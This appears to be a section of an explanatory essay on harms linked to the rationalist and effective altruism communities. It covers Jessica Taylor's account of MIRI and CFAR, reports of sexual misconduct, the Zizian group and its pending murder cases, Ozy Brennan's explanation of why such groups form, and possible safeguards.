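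### Jessica Taylor's account of MIRI and CFAR

Some readers thought Leverage was an exception and that the established rationalist organisations had better norms. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, disagreed, writing on LessWrong later that October that most of what people condemned at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR.

Taylor had suffered a psychotic breakdown in 2017 and spent time in hospital. She described a workplace where colleagues believed the world might end soon and that very few people could prevent it. MIRI had begun to keep much of its research secret, even between colleagues. She said someone discouraged her from writing about when advanced AI might arrive, arguing that open discussion could bring it closer. Her friends also talked at length about one another's hidden motives, and some took seriously the idea that one person could plant something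 harmful in another's mind.

Several people who knew the organisations disagreed with parts of this description. Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, thought much of the trouble came from one circle of friends, some of them hostile to MIRI and CFAR. Taylor disputed his account. The disagreement matters for judging who was responsible, because an employer can control its secrecy rules but has little say over whom its staff socialise with. It matters less to someone deciding whether to move to Berkeley, who would meet both the employers and the friends.

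Nobody can tell from one case what caused a psychotic breakdown, which can happen to people in any job. Taylor's account is better evidence about judgement than about harm. If researchers can't discuss their work or publish their doubts about how soon AI will arrive, colleagues will find it harder to find errors. Salamon's admission that she kept quiet when she disagreed with MIRI supports this part of the account.

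### Reports of sexual misconduct

In 2023 TIME published seven accounts of sexual harassment, coercion and assault in the effective altruism movement. According to 34th Street Magazine, the women described communities that weighed their complaints against the good the accused men might do in their careers. One said members get used to overriding their gut feelings because those feelings aren't rational, and another called the result "misogyny encoded in math".

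The calculation they describe is poor even by the movement's own standards. It counts a promising man's future work but leaves out the work lost when women leave, when people who hear about them never join, and when he harms someone else. It also gives people a reason to exaggerate their own importance.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote the essay on movement growth, said publicly that he was the man in one of the accounts. He apologised and resigned from the board of Effective Ventures' British charity. In 2021, the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team had already heard about his conduct. His case is therefore better established than the others, which remain allegations.

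CFAR had made a similar mistake earlier. A community panel had looked into a man who had volunteered at CFAR's events and advised against excluding him. In 2018, after former partners publicly accused him of abuse, CFAR barred him, and it later apologised for how it had handled the matter. Members of such a panel may know the accused and admire his work, and few are trained in investigation.

34th Street Magazine reports a more recent account from a woman it calls Alice (not the imagined Alice mentioned earlier). She attended the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for 13- to 19-year-olds that Coefficient Giving and the FTX Future Fund funded. She says that on the last night, an instructor took her away from a party to debate whether biological differences explained men's greater success in logical work and in effective altruism. He set a timer and said she could leave when it went off. She was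 crying by then, but stayed to argue. She says two other men also challenged her beliefs during the programme, and she has since limited her contact with the movement.

Berkey told the magazine that effective altruists had often failed to condemn bad behaviour, but he did not think the problem was unique to them. Hassan thought there might be a special cause, because a movement that wants radical moral progress has to let people discuss offensive ideas. But that openness does not explain why an instructor should test such an idea on a student late at night, and a student who depends on his good opinion is in a weak position to tell him to stop.

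### The Zizians

The worst harm involves a group that the main institutions had already excluded. Jack LaSota, who goes by Ziz, came to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016 to work on the dangers of AI. She read LessWrong and attended CFAR events, and some of her associates were also on the edges of the community. They were vegans and anarchists, and most were transgender or non-binary. To escape high rents, several lived on boats, including an old tugboat they sailed from Alaska, and later in converted trucks.

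LaSota taught that the two halves of a person's brain could have different genders and conflicting values, and that one half might be good and the other evil. Members tried to put one half to sleep at a time, which in practice meant losing sleep. One member died by suicide in 2018. An anonymous rationalist blamed the sleep technique, and LaSota wrote that the member had not done it properly. The group also drew on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's idea about how to choose when others can predict one's choices. On one reading, a person who would never give in to threats gives others no reason to threaten them. LaSota's circle took this to mean they must totally resist anything they thought wrong. Someone who thinks this way may treat an ordinary compromise as surrender, but no court has found that this reasoning motivated any of the killings.

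Salamon tried to keep LaSota out of a CFAR fellowship because of LaSota's behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled her. After more staff raised concerns, CFAR stopped inviting LaSota. In 2019 LaSota and three others protested at a CFAR retreat in robes and masks. They accused CFAR and MIRI of discriminating against transgender women and misusing donations, among other things. Police wrongly believed the four were armed and arrested them. The protesters sued over their treatment, and the court dismissed the case. The name "Zizians" comes from an anonymous rationalist's warning about LaSota and her friends. They reject the name, and LaSota's lawyers deny that they formed a cult.

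News reports link six deaths to the group. Two of the dead, Emma Borhanian and Ophelia Bauckholt, were associates of LaSota. The landlord Curtis Lind shot Borhanian while, he said, she and others were attacking him, and a border agent shot Bauckholt. Prosecutors have brought charges over every death except Bauckholt's. No convictions for the killings had been reported by late 2026.

| Event | Accused | Main charges | State of the case |
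|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Curtis Lind in Vallejo, California, November 2022 | Alexander Leatham and Suri Dao | Attempted murder of Lind; murder over Borhanian's death | Trial due in January 2027 |
| Deaths of Richard and Rita Zajko in Pennsylvania, December 2022 | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko | Murder, burglary, conspiracy | Charges brought in June 2026; she denies involvement |
| Killing of Lind, January 2025 | Maximilian Snyder | Murder | Not-guilty plea; possible death penalty |
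| Killing of border agent David Maland in Vermont, January 2025 | Teresa Youngblut | Murder, assault on two other agents, firearms offences | Not-guilty pleas; possible death penalty |

The first attack followed a dispute over rent. Courthouse News' *Judge continues trial of two radical ‘Zizian’ followers for attempted murder* (2025) reports prosecutors' account that Dao asked Lind to look at a leak two days before the sheriff was due to evict the tenants. Someone hit Lind on the head, and he woke with a sword through his body and three tenants standing over him with knives. He shot two of them, killing Borhanian. Prosecutors also charged the other two with her murder, on the theory that their attack had caused her death.

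Lind was expected to testify against them. According to the complaint reported in Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025), Snyder lay in wait for Lind and stabbed him to stop him testifying. Hopkins (2025) reports that Snyder pleaded not guilty. From jail, Snyder dictated a long letter addressed to Yudkowsky, saying he was no longer his follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime."

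Three days after Lind's death, border agents stopped Youngblut and Bauckholt on a Vermont motorway. Federal investigators say Youngblut drew a pistol and fired at Maland without warning. Her lawyer says the shots came near the end of a 36-minute stop, after agents had forcibly ordered both people out of the car, and that at least one agent fired. Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026) reports both versions and the lawyer's complaint that prosecutors had shared little of their evidence after 18 months. Keays's *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* (2026) reports that the September 2026 hearing was the first in over a year.

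The Pennsylvania case also remains uncertain. According to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026), the district attorney believes that Michelle Zajko either shot her parents or acted with those who did. Zajko has written that she did not murder them, and has suggested in court filings that her father might have killed her mother and then himself. *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the district attorney said there was still no "smoking gun". Zajko is also charged with providing the gun that killed Maland.

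LaSota herself faces no charge over the deaths. Police arrested her in Maryland in February 2025 with Zajko and another associate, Daniel Blank. All three face state charges of trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs. LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive and will represent herself in that case, according to Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026).

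### Brennan's explanation

In 2025 Ozy Brennan, who had earlier answered the TESCREAL argument, wrote another essay for Asterisk about why the rationalist community had produced several groups like these. Brennan belongs to the community and talked to people who had been close to the groups.

According to Brennan, Yudkowsky's essays suggest that people can learn a better way of thinking and use it to protect the future of humanity. Some readers arrive expecting a teacher who will make this happen, and are open to anyone who offers to be one. Brennan thinks a group is more likely to go wrong if its members are cut off from other people, believe that an enormous amount depends on them, and spend long hours discussing each other's psychology.

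These conditions could work together. Isolated members lack friends who would tell them that an idea sounds mad. If the fate of the world is at stake, exhaustion or cruelty can seem minor by comparison. Psychological discussion then lets a leader dismiss a member's doubt as a symptom, by asking where it comes from instead of whether it is right.

The table compares the three groups with MATS, where people also live and work together and believe that the stakes are very high.

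| Group | Isolation | What members thought was at stake | Discussion of members' psychology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage Research | Many shared work, housing and friends | Transforming the world | Long debugging sessions |
| Taylor's circle around MIRI | Secret research, but a wide social circle | Human extinction | Frequent among friends, by her account |
| Zizians | Boats and trucks; Bauckholt and Youngblut cut off old friends | Extinction and the treatment of animals | Central to LaSota's teaching |
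| MATS | Ten weeks of shared work and housing | Human extinction | Not part of the programme |

The explanation fits Leverage and the Zizians well but Taylor's circle less well, since she had plenty of contact with people outside MIRI. Judging by MATS, shared housing and fear of extinction are not enough to make a group dangerous. Of the three conditions, long psychological discussion most clearly distinguishes the troubled groups from MATS, though MATS also has a fixed end date and gives people research to finish.

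But Brennan started from groups that had gone wrong, and there may have been many isolated, intense households that argued about their feelings every night and never harmed anyone. Causation could also run the other way, because people already in distress may withdraw from old friends and want to talk about their minds. The conditions can't explain why only one of these groups has faced murder charges. They also don't account for most of the sexual misconduct reports, which came from a large and fairly open movement where the overlap between friendships, romantic relationships and jobs is a more likely cause.

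### What a few cases say about risk

Defenders of the communities reply that a few terrible groups are weak evidence of what members usually experience. Courthouse News counted roughly ten known Zizians, while thousands of people have used LessWrong or attended CFAR's programmes.

A rough calculation partly supports the reply. If 10,000 people took part in the communities over ten years, the four alleged murders would amount to four a year per 100,000 people, close to the American average of about five. But the communities consist largely of graduates, many with well-paid jobs, who commit far fewer murders than the average American, so even this rate would be surprisingly high. All four deaths also involve one tiny group, so the result depends almost entirely on whether that group still counts as part of the community years after CFAR excluded it.

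Nobody has figures on how common less extreme harm is. Seven accounts in a magazine can't show whether women in effective altruism face more harassment than women in university departments or technology companies. Many victims never report what happened, and some of those who do may ask the institution to keep it confidential. An anonymous survey with the same questions in all three settings would help, particularly if it included people who had left.

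A low rate would not excuse how institutions handled the cases they knew about. CFAR's staff saw warning signs in LaSota, and the community health team knew about Cotton-Barratt's conduct well before the public did.

### Safeguards

The Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team takes complaints, advises local organisers and can bar people from the movement's conferences. It can act on conduct that is harmful but not criminal, and on complaints from people who don't want to go to the police. But it belongs to one of the movement's central institutions, so a complaint about a senior figure may concern someone the team's colleagues know well. An outside investigator would be more independent, but would cost more and be less likely to hear rumours early.

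Excluding someone protects an organisation's events better than it protects the people who leave with that person. After CFAR stopped inviting LaSota, her associates had less contact with people who might have noticed their growing isolation. The anonymous warning about the group reached other rationalists years before the killings and may have kept some of them away, but it can't have done much for those who already saw rationalist institutions as enemies.

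Open criticism is another protection, and both communities allow a good deal of it. The former Columbia president wrote about leaving at the request of someone who wanted to hear the concerns, and Taylor published her complaints on the community's own website. But people who hope for a job or grant in a small field have good reasons to stay silent. Alice asked for a false name because people had already attacked her for criticising the movement.

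Some protections don't require a committee. Programmes for teenagers can forbid instructors from taking a student aside alone, as many schools do. Employers can leave psychological exercises to people who have no power over an employee's job. Members can keep friends outside the community. Housing is a harder problem because rents in Berkeley are high and many newcomers could not move there without a shared house. A fellowship that provides rooms can at least promise that fellows who fall out with a mentor may stay until the programme ends.
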